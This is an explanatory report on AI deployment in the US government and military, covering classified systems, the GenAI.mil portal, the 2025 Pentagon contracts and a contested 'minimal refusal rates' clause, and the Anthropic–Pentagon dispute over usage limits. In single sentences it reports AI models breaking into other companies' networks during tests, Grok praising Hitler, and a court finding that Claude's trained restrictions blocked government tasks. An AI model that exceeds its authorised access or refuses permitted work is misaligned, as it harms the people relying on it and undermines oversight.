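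In 2025, OpenAI put a model on a classified network for the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories. OpenAI announced that it had agreed to deploy a reasoning model, with Microsoft's help, on Venado, a government-owned supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from the Livermore and Sandia laboratories also use. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network that year, and OpenAI's o3 model was running on it by August (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). In February 2026, OpenAI said it had not rushed into a contract for classified deployment because it did not think its safeguards were ready, but it was presumably referring only to the Pentagon.

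xAI launched its government products in July 2025, on the day the Pentagon announced its award to the company. It called them Grok for Government, as quoted in Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*, and later changed the name to xAI for Government. xAI (2025) promised custom national security models for certain customers and said that its models would "soon" be available in classified environments. In December, in xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025), the company was still describing "government-optimized" models for classified work as something it would provide. It did not explain in either announcement what it would optimize, or whether the models would refuse less.

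Google mainly changed how it delivered the model. In April 2025, Shirodkar's *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* announced that Gemini would run on Google Distributed Cloud, which customers can install in their own buildings and keep off the internet. The air-gapped version of that system was already authorized for secret and top secret missions. Impact Level 6 authorization followed in May (Palmer, 2025), and Google made Gemini generally available on the air-gapped system on 27 August (SiliconANGLE, *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption*, 2025). Shirodkar did not mention training the model specially for government use. Customers could instead let Gemini look things up in their own documents, which Google presented as a way to avoid retraining it.

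Authorization does not show that anyone used the product. Anthropic's complaint of March 2026 cites press reports that Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. If those reports were right, Google's clearances had not yet led to any use of Gemini there. The claim also seems to conflict with Microsoft's version of GPT-4 for top secret networks, unless the reports left out intelligence users or no longer considered GPT-4 a frontier model.

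### Safety testing

Anthropic said that Claude Gov had undergone "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models, but it gave no results in the announcement. The results matter more than usual here because some safety tests measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and a model trained to refuse less may well score differently. An outsider cannot tell how much the model changed just from knowing that the tests were the same.

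Neither xAI nor Google reported safety tests when they announced their government products. Tests of the commercial models are still a fair guide to Gemini and to the ordinary GPT-4o in ChatGPT Gov, though not to how those models perform on classified material. Such tests are a poor guide to custom models like those xAI promised.

The government has also run its own tests. Anthropic says in its complaint that in 2024 it became the first frontier developer to work with the Energy Department on evaluating a model in a top secret environment. The lawsuit also revealed how the Pentagon tests Claude, but not the results. Officials may have good reason to classify the prompts, which could reveal what analysts are working on, but the reason for classifying an overall error or refusal rate is less clear.

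### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified portal for commercial AI models, is much more visible than any of these systems. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived nearly nine months later, on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are all cleared for Impact Level 5. OpenAI's version, ChatGPT Mil, is for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

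Claude never joined them because the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree on the terms of use. Security was not the obstacle, because Claude had held Impact Level 5 authorization since June 2025.

The Pentagon has reported that GenAI.mil has hundreds of thousands of agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) and 1.3 million users, which would be about two in five of the people with access. But a user may be someone who logged in once, and some people log in because they have to. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff had to run work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. Such a rule increases the number of users even if it doesn't improve the work.

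Another official complained to Vincent in September 2026 that GenAI.mil had no API, the connection that lets other software use a model, and did not work inside an email inbox. This official paid for Claude at home and estimated that it did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, and part of the difference may come from the government's computers rather than its models.

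The same official also said, "I can't build agents", which is odd given the Pentagon's count of agents created. A GenAI.mil team was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents that July. The Pentagon is probably counting fairly simple tools, such as saved instructions for a repeated task, while the official wanted software that could work across email and other programs. The count also doesn't show how many agents are still in use.

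The Pentagon could clear up much of this by publishing how often people use GenAI.mil, for what kinds of work, and with what error rates. The portal holds no classified data, so classification should not prevent this. Even complete figures would leave out the classified networks, where a few dozen people choosing targets could matter more than a million doing routine paperwork.

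## The July 2025 Pentagon contracts and the lawsuit that disclosed them

The Pentagon announced its agreements with the four frontier developers as it signed them, giving a price and a sentence or two about the work. The terms were not public for more than a year. During that time, the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over how to extend one of the agreements, and most people who debated the dispute had never seen the contract. In September 2026, The Intercept described more than 400 pages of contract documents, which it had obtained through a FOIA lawsuit with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

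### The announcements

The Pentagon awarded contracts to OpenAI on 16 June 2025 and to Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July, each worth up to $200 million. The official notices describe all four in almost the same words. Each company was to build prototypes for "critical national security challenges" in warfighting and in "enterprise domains", the Pentagon's term for office work.

The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) does not mention xAI. It lists the third AI award that day under AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco. That company must be xAI's contracting arm, because the press release issued the same day lists awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the official notices name the other three, OpenAI in June and Anthropic and Google in July.

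In that press release, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office wrote that the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". An agentic system carries out tasks and produces text. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* gives the example of planning a vacation, where a chatbot can suggest an itinerary, while an agent can book the hotel with the customer's credit card. The military had already tried agents on staff work that people used to do.

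CDAO did not list the mission areas. Its head, Doug Matty, spoke of warfighting tasks, intelligence, business and enterprise information systems, which together cover nearly all of the Pentagon's work. The companies were no more specific. OpenAI illustrated the benefits of its government work with a trial in Pennsylvania, where state employees saved about 105 minutes a day on routine tasks. Anthropic described a two-year agreement to prototype capabilities "that advance U.S. national security".

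### How much the Pentagon committed

At signing, the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 on each of the July agreements, the same amount as on OpenAI's. The total for all four was just under $8 million, compared with the $800 million in most headlines. CDAO would have to exercise every option on every contract to reach the full amount, and Breaking Defense noted at the time that this was not guaranteed. OpenAI was then reporting annualized revenue of $10 billion, so its first $2 million from CDAO equaled less than two hours of revenue.

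Later figures are incomplete. OpenAI's total had hardly changed by the end of March 2026. HigherGov's entries for Anthropic's agreement (*HQ08832590014*) and AIQ Phase each show about $2.0 million obligated, but both date from 15 August 2025, a month after the awards, so they would exclude any money the Pentagon added during the following year. The public record therefore supports a figure of about $8 million committed, and possibly more. These records do not track payments, so they do not show how much was spent.

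Although the sums were small, the Pentagon used Anthropic's technology under the pilot to analyze imagery and other intelligence data, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). This was separate from its use of Claude through Palantir. Either $2 million paid for a good deal of work, or some of the money came from elsewhere in the budget.

Outsiders have poor tools for checking these contracts. Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that other transaction agreements do not appear on USASpending.gov, the main public website for federal spending, because they fall outside the ordinary procurement rules. The database that did list them was open to anyone until late February 2026, when the government began redirecting its users to SAM.gov, which requires an account for these records and limits automated downloads.

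Poulson found that almost nobody had noticed Cyber Command's $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI in the months since its signing. The only human discussion of it seemed to be a LinkedIn post by a procurement analysis firm. Poulson also reported that a security researcher, Ronald Lovelace, had inserted two fake $1 payments to OpenAI into the official databases to expose a weakness, and that the entries were still there. Lovelace said the sums could have been any size. None of this information was classified, and better bookkeeping could have made all of it available to the public.

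### What the contract papers added

The government released the July 2025 agreements and later amendments, which show a much closer relationship than a sale of software licenses would involve. According to The Intercept, all four agreements contain a two-way "information sharing" provision.

The Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions, the threats it faces and its plans for adopting AI. It could also give them benchmark datasets, or sets of test tasks, drawn from military work. A developer can use these to measure how well its model handles, say, a logistics problem, and improve the model where it does badly. But a model trained on the test questions will score well on them whether or not it has become better at the job. If the Pentagon wants to use its benchmarks to choose between suppliers, it has to withhold some of them.

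In return, the companies promised to advise CDAO on its AI strategy, comment on the Pentagon's adoption plans, and brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Google would also report on how adversaries use AI, in both classified and unclassified sessions, and lead seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy specialists from all four companies would join tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a simulated crisis.

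This exchange was probably worth more to the companies than the first $2 million. A developer that knows what the Pentagon plans to adopt, and has helped shape those plans, has an advantage over a rival that has to wait for a solicitation. Ordinary procurement rules restrict a company from competing for a purchase if it wrote the specifications, with exceptions for firms that developed the product. Those rules do not apply to other transaction agreements. An agency may write similar safeguards into an agreement but does not have to. Even under the ordinary rules, it would be unclear whether the restriction applied, because giving general advice on strategy is very different from drafting a specification.

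The Pentagon hoped that regular contact would let the companies refine their models step by step for real problems in "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". This is a sensible reason for the arrangement, because a developer cannot easily fix a model's mistakes in intelligence work without knowing what intelligence analysts do.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and military conflict at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that these seemed to be the first documents to spell out the extent of the collaboration. Goodfriend described company engineers "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Goodfriend also thought the documents cast doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later defended in public, because both companies had already signed contracts covering "autonomous systems".

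The first point is well supported for the planning of the work, but less so for the killing. The contracts list purposes from warfighting to logistics, and the released text does not tie a particular engineer or product to a strike. The second point depends on the loose phrase "autonomous system", which may mean a drone that picks its own targets, a supply truck, or a program that sorts maintenance requests. Anthropic could therefore have signed the 2025 agreement and still objected in good faith to weapons that fire without a human decision. The phrase does show that the original contracts settled little. They named a field of work, and the parties argued about the limits only when they came to extend the agreements to classified networks in 2026.

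The government blacked out some of the most useful passages, including the descriptions of the later deliverables and the whole text of a section headed "System Oversight" in OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026. The Intercept found no such section in the documents on Google and xAI. Its absence is weak evidence that those companies accepted less oversight, because the government had not yet handed over their agreements for classified networks.

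### Companies that forecast their own risks

All four companies also agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", meaning predictions of what might go wrong with their upcoming models. According to the contracts, frontier laboratories can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise" because they know what the next generation of models will look like and have developed methods of forecasting the dangers.

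Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who also objected to the conflict of interest, told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and had favored risks that flatter the industry, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. Khlaaf also questioned whether the laboratories were fit to make such forecasts, since OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their own models broke into other companies' computer networks during tests. Khlaaf called it a "subversion of democratic processes" to let such firms decide which risks count in matters of life and death.

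There is some tension in this argument. The break-ins are a good reason to doubt the companies' control over their models, but they also make many of the supposedly far-fetched forecasts more credible, because those forecasts had warned that models would act in ways their makers did not intend. The public also learned of the break-ins because the companies disclosed them. An outside assessor who saw only the finished product might have learned of the behavior much later.

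There is a strong case for using the contracts to forecast AI capabilities, but a weak one for using them to approve models for use. Only the developer knows what its unreleased model can do, so the Pentagon should ask. But the seller should not decide whether a model is reliable enough for a targeting staff. Khlaaf made this point when CDAO announced the awards. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf called independent assessment of suppliers' claims a long-standing "core requirement" for military and safety-critical systems. As an example of the danger, Khlaaf cited xAI's Grok model, which had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" shortly before xAI's award, after the company changed the model's instructions.

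The Pentagon runs its own tests, at least on Claude. The forecasts do little harm if officials read them alongside the test results, but become a serious problem if officials use them instead, which is tempting for an office with few people who can run the tests. The published papers include none of the forecasts, so outsiders cannot judge whether Khlaaf's description of them is fair.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

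The passage in the released papers that caused by far the most trouble is in P00003, an amended version of OpenAI's agreement. Among other things, OpenAI was to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The amendment defines these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The amendment does not list the problem sets or the kinds of request that the models should stop refusing.

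The FOIA request had asked only for final, signed contracts and excluded drafts. Nothing on the document marked it as a draft. A separate paper, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, records OpenAI's consent to an expanded version, P00003. The Intercept nevertheless asked whether this text was final, and the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit confirmed that it was the signed and executed contract.

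The Intercept then contacted OpenAI for comment. Within hours the same lawyer asked its reporters to disregard the confirmation, because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the Pentagon's research chief, suggested in an interview that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" and that the document might be a draft, but was not sure what it was. Tiedeman promised to explain fully how FOIA officers had selected the wrong paper, how the Pentagon had cleared it and how its lawyers had vouched for it, but then stopped answering questions. Days later the government's lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but did not say when.

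OpenAI's denial was firmer. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the document seemed to be an earlier Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the language and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon's spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said only that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. OpenAI signed a further amendment on 27 February, so Bliss's statement could be true even if the clause had been in force for the three weeks before that.

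OpenAI is probably right about the signed text. Evans's account is specific, and a false one would be risky while a lawsuit could still make the original public. But the public has only the word of the two parties to the contract, one of which had given the opposite answer a few hours earlier. Either party could settle the question by publishing the executed version. Neither appears to have done so by early December 2026, and no correction to The Intercept's report has come to light.

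According to OpenAI, the Pentagon drafted the clause and asked for it. The request is less surprising than the headlines suggested. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help rank targets for drone strikes, it declined, and a military that may lawfully carry out such strikes will want a model that helps. Anthropic had also openly advertised a government version of Claude that refused less. "Minimal" goes further than "less", but how much further would depend on how OpenAI and the Pentagon measured refusals and which kinds of request they counted. Khlaaf took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards", which may be too strong, because a company can combine a model that rarely refuses with other safeguards, such as separate filters or limits in the contract.

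The 27 February amendment kept the heading about testing and refining "Mission Models", so OpenAI seems to have accepted some version of the task. The government redacted everything under the heading, including any new definition. It had released the earlier wording without apparent concern for security, so it is hard to see why the entire later passage should be secret.

The episode also shows a weakness in FOIA. People who request records depend on the agency to find the right file, and they have no catalogue to check it against. Here the error, if it was one, made an embarrassing document public. A similar error could leave a final contract unreleased, and the people who requested it would be unlikely to find out.

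### Why the government blacked out the text

The Intercept describes the grounds for deleting the new deliverables as military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, which most likely means FOIA Exemptions 1 and 4.

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under a presidential order. The agency has to explain to the court what harm the release might do, and judges usually accept a plausible explanation because they are reluctant to overrule the military on what would help an enemy. Only the government can lift this protection, so OpenAI could not publish a classified passage of its own contract.

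Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that someone outside the government has supplied in confidence. It became easier to use in 2019, when the Supreme Court decided *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Many courts had previously required proof that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Court dropped that test and held that information is confidential at least where the owner customarily keeps it private and has given it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

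The exemption fits a developer's prices or software design well, but it fits a list of deliverables less well. If Pentagon officials wrote the list themselves, it did not come from the company. OpenAI, for example, attributes the wording of the refusal clause to the Pentagon. A company can also waive the protection at any time. OpenAI published the surveillance and autonomous weapons terms of its February 2026 agreement, but did not give The Intercept the full contract when its reporters asked.

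FOIA also requires an agency to release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. A requester who doubts that an entire section is exempt can raise this requirement in court. The Intercept was still receiving documents through its lawsuit when it published its first articles.

The Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) announces a separate lawsuit, on behalf of the nonprofit news organization The War Horse, for records of how senior military officials use generative AI. Unlike contracts, these records could show what people do with the models. They would also be harder to release, because an officer's questions to a chatbot may contain secrets even when the contract for the chatbot does not.

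### What the AI inventories leave out

Nobody should have to sue for a basic list of what the government uses AI for. Civilian agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, so nobody has to sue them for one. An entry typically describes a tool's purpose, its stage of development and whether the agency considers it high-impact.

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish lists of their AI uses. The White House budget office exempted national security and defense systems from its new guidance on federal AI in April 2025, according to China Daily (2025). The exemption depends as much on which agency does the work as on how sensitive the work is. OpenAI's government business brought together existing projects with NASA, the Treasury and the Air Force Research Laboratory, among others, according to Breaking Defense (2025). NASA and the Treasury have to list their ordinary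 uses of a chatbot, but the Air Force laboratory does not, even if its staff use the same chatbot to summarize the same kind of unclassified paper.

A public inventory of uses would help answer questions that the contracts leave open. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon had assured it that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services. Poulson observed that OpenAI's agreement with Cyber Command, whose chief has traditionally also run the NSA, was active at the time. The agreement is compatible with the assurance, since Cyber Command is a military command and had bought training. But the two staffs work closely together, and without a list of uses, outsiders cannot tell where one organization's access ends.

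There are good reasons to keep some entries secret. An entry saying that an agency uses a model to translate intercepts in a particular language could warn speakers of that language. The Pentagon could still publish its unclassified office uses and give a total for the rest. It already announces how many people use GenAI.mil, so it evidently does not consider all such information dangerous.

### AI for classification decisions

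The Pentagon believes that it classifies too much and hopes that AI will help. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of automated classification, to begin on a small scale within six months. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes his memorandum. The pilot will use a set of Air Force tools called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), and the Air Force's top civilian will be in charge.

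The tools are meant for original classification, the first decision about whether a piece of information is secret and at what level. Hundreds of officials can make this decision. Everyone else who writes a document on the subject then follows it, so one mistake can spread through thousands of files. If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become the Pentagon's single official reference for all such decisions.

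An Air Force notice from August 2026 describes old software, outdated guidance, many errors, frequent overclassification and a backlog of about 140 million pages on paper. Some people have waited years for a reply to a FOIA request. Feinberg's memorandum says the present procedures delay the release of important information and erode public trust.

Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce errors in both directions, and that most of the information is probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. But a faster system can also make mistakes faster. Wallin also said that an adversary may piece together something secret from many documents that were each safe to release alone. A tool that judges one page at a time would probably miss this.

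The pilot could make it easier to get documents about AI contracts that officials have marked secret out of habit, but much depends on how readily the software classifies documents. If the Air Force trains it on past decisions, it may learn to overclassify as people do. Officials will probably also tune it to overclassify if they punish leaks more than needless secrecy. The pilot will not affect redactions made for commercial confidentiality.

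The Pentagon did not immediately tell Lawrence which AI models the pilot would use. If they come from one of the four companies with CDAO agreements, that company's product will help determine what the public may read about the company. If nobody reviews the software's decisions, a plaintiff in a FOIA case could reasonably ask the court whether anyone with the power to classify a passage had done so.

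## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over "any lawful use"

Anthropic began supplying Claude to the US military in 2024, and its terms for the Pentagon always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon accepted these limits until late 2025, when it asked Anthropic to drop them. Anthropic refused. By 6 March 2026, President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Hegseth had designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Such a designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it lets the Pentagon exclude the supplier's products.

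### The January strategy

The Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy on 9 January in which Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers. The under secretary for acquisition had 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits set by the vendor.

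Hegseth gave the instruction in a passage that also rejects diversity programs and "ideological 'tuning'" of models. He thus treated usage limits and political bias as one problem, though they have little in common. A biased model misinforms its users, but prohibiting one use in a contract doesn't change the model's answers in other uses.

Other parts of the strategy made the dispute more consequential. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, so the Pentagon would keep receiving new versions with whatever behavior developers had trained into them. One of the strategy's seven lead projects was to build AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The project is described as decision support, which leaves room for a human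 to give the order, but it is close enough to autonomous weapons to explain why both sides thought Anthropic's limit mattered in practice. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of models that do not reliably do what people intend.

### What each side offered

The negotiations began in the fall of 2025, before the strategy, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued over the issue by email and exchanged draft contract language. The contents of the emails became public later, when the government had to file them in court.

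Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept two. On 15 January, Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the proposed limits. Amodei wrote that they were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He later said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making autonomous weapons more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases".

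According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions. This was a concession, since a ban with exceptions is looser than one without them, but it backfired when Michael later cited it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond the usage limits themselves. Still, Michael had reason to find the offer useless for emergencies, because the crew of an air defense battery could not stop to call Anthropic for permission.

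### The ultimatum

By February both sides were arguing in public. Amodei had called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies in a January essay, and he discussed the subject with The New York Times on 12 February. Reporters quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government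 direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused on 26 February and called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. The threats are partly compatible, because an unreliable supplier is most dangerous to a buyer that depends on its product. But forcing a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the armed forces would make no sense, so the Defense Production Act threat suggests that Hegseth mainly wanted Claude on better terms.

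### The president's order and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and similar agencies to phase it out. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that Anthropic would be designated a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

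Civilian agencies, which had no part in the argument about weapons, complied quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it the next day. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed early the next week.

Michael wrote a four-page memorandum afterward, on 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notices on 4 March. One designation rests on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a 2010 law about the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other rests on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology that the government buys. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that no earlier use of § 4713 is publicly known, and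 that the government had used the wider 2018 law only once, against a Swiss company with ties to Russia. The courts have since disagreed over whether the designations were legal.

The formal notices were much narrower than Hegseth's post. They excluded Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and subcontracts, but an aircraft maker could still use Claude for its commercial business. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, on 5 March, Amodei (2026) made this point to reassure customers and offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the changeover. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered all components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days (the district court dates this order to 5 March, and Anthropic's brief to 6 March). The Pentagon also cancelled its July 2025 agreement with Anthropic.

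On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determinations, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had written a memorandum calling Anthropic a "hostile party" and an "unacceptable" threat. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because if a few more contract changes could have settled the dispute, Michael probably did not think that Anthropic would sabotage the armed forces.

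In his memorandum, Michael also accused Anthropic of using the talks for "public relations". The company did get some good publicity from the dispute. Amodei told employees that the public saw them "as the heroes" and that Claude was second in the app store, according to a court order of 8 April excerpted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). But Anthropic told the California court that it stood to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if all the government's measures took effect.

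Classification explains little of what outsiders could not find out about these events. Anthropic did not see the documents behind the designations until after it sued on 9 March. Hegseth wrote to the congressional committees at the time. He did not tell them in those letters what milder measures the Pentagon had considered, even though the law requires the Pentagon to find that none was reasonably available. The court has since quoted the memorandum and the emails in a public order.

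### Why "lawful" was not enough for Anthropic

The clearest example is data that the government buys. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that investigators generally need a warrant to get records of a phone's past movements from the phone company. But apps on the same phone also collect its location, and data brokers sell those records to anyone who pays. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought. The agency was buying bulk location data that included phones in the United States. It said its staff had received permission to search the American records five times in two and a half years.

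A phone's location records don't include a name, but they show where the phone spends its nights and days. Property records give the name of the person living at the nighttime address, and an employer's website may show who works at the daytime one. The phone's other stops might include a clinic, a mosque and a protest. An analyst could always build such a profile of one person, but profiling a million people would have taken a huge number of analysts. A frontier model can read the messy sources, match them and write the profiles cheaply enough to make a million feasible. Amodei argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with what AI can do, and that each piece of data may be innocuous until someone combines it with the others.

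The argument is sound, with two qualifications. First, some rules apply to purchased data. Pentagon intelligence units need an authorized purpose to collect information on Americans, and the five searches show that the agency had restrained itself. But the executive branch made most of these rules and can loosen them without asking Congress. Second, Anthropic's prohibition would not have stopped the purchases or kept the Pentagon from analyzing the data with ordinary software or another company's model. It would have kept Claude out of the work, which matters most if Claude is much better at it than the alternatives.

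The scope of the prohibition also depends on the word "mass", which has no settled legal meaning. Amodei supports lawful counterintelligence, so Claude could presumably help profile the contacts of a suspected spy. A company lawyer and a Pentagon lawyer could disagree in good faith about whether it could also help profile 5,000 people who attended a conference with the suspect.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

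For autonomous weapons, "lawful" depends heavily on a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department last rewrote in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase it does not define. It also requires realistic tests and approval by senior officials both before formal development and before the military fields the weapon.

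The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander may exercise the necessary judgment by deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. Some systems are exempt from the senior review, including human-supervised defenses that fire automatically at incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Software that only recommends targets to a person is not an autonomous weapon under the definition, even if that person approves the recommendations very quickly.

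Because the directive is a policy and not a statute, the Pentagon can change it. The law requires it to notify the defense committees within 30 days of a change, but it does not need their approval. Hegseth's January strategy also created a "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements" that slow the adoption of AI. Read literally, that authority could cover parts of the directive. A vendor that accepted "any lawful use" in January because it was satisfied with the rules on autonomous weapons could be bound by different rules by July.

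### The Pentagon's case

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the Pentagon's main argument in April when he wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Voters can remove a president, but they can't remove Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If a company's private morals determine what the armed forces may do with a standard tool, the public loses some control over its own defense, and the next company's morals may be worse.

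Amodei agreed with the principle, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The two sides disagreed about whether a company takes part in those decisions when it refuses to sell for certain purposes. Normally it does not. Hegseth's own remark about the many other vendors suggests that Anthropic had no veto, because a buyer with alternatives can go elsewhere. But Pentagon officials had also called Claude "far and away the best" model, and it was reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems. Switching in early 2026 meant months of work and possibly a worse tool. Hegseth's complaint was strongest while the Pentagon depended on Claude, and the Pentagon could reduce that dependence by buying from more suppliers.

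Blanche's argument also assumes that someone other than the user decides what is lawful. In secret work, the Pentagon's own lawyers usually decide, in opinions that few outsiders read. Hegseth can also rewrite the most important rule on autonomous weapons. "Any lawful use" therefore leaves most of the practical limits to the executive branch, with a smaller role for Congress and the courts.

Two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel accepted the Pentagon's other argument, about dependable supply, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute over an operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank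 close to Trump, Thayer (2026) made a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer argued that a company may decline the government's business, but that a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who rely on it.

This argument is better than Michael's original one, which wrongly assumed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The D.C. Circuit's majority answered that the Pentagon would need new versions anyway, since it cannot use models that "remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A refusal at a bad moment affects a soldier the same way whether it comes from a kill switch or from training.

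But a contract clause does not solve this problem, because a vendor can sign "any lawful use" and still deliver a model that refuses lawful requests, by design or by accident. The government's lawyers more or less conceded this in the California case when they said their fear of a sabotaged replacement model applied "regardless of" the Pentagon's contractual rights. If so, signing on 27 February would not have made Claude any safer to use. Anthropic argued that a real saboteur would have accepted the terms quietly. The Pentagon can learn something from an open refusal about what the company might train into its models, but it can also use that refusal to decide what to test for.

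The designation may affect how other AI suppliers deal with the Pentagon. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that Anthropic's successor would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. That risk makes suppliers more compliant, but it also gives every supplier a reason to keep quiet about flaws the Pentagon needs to know about, since reporting them might look like reluctance.

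### Anthropic's case

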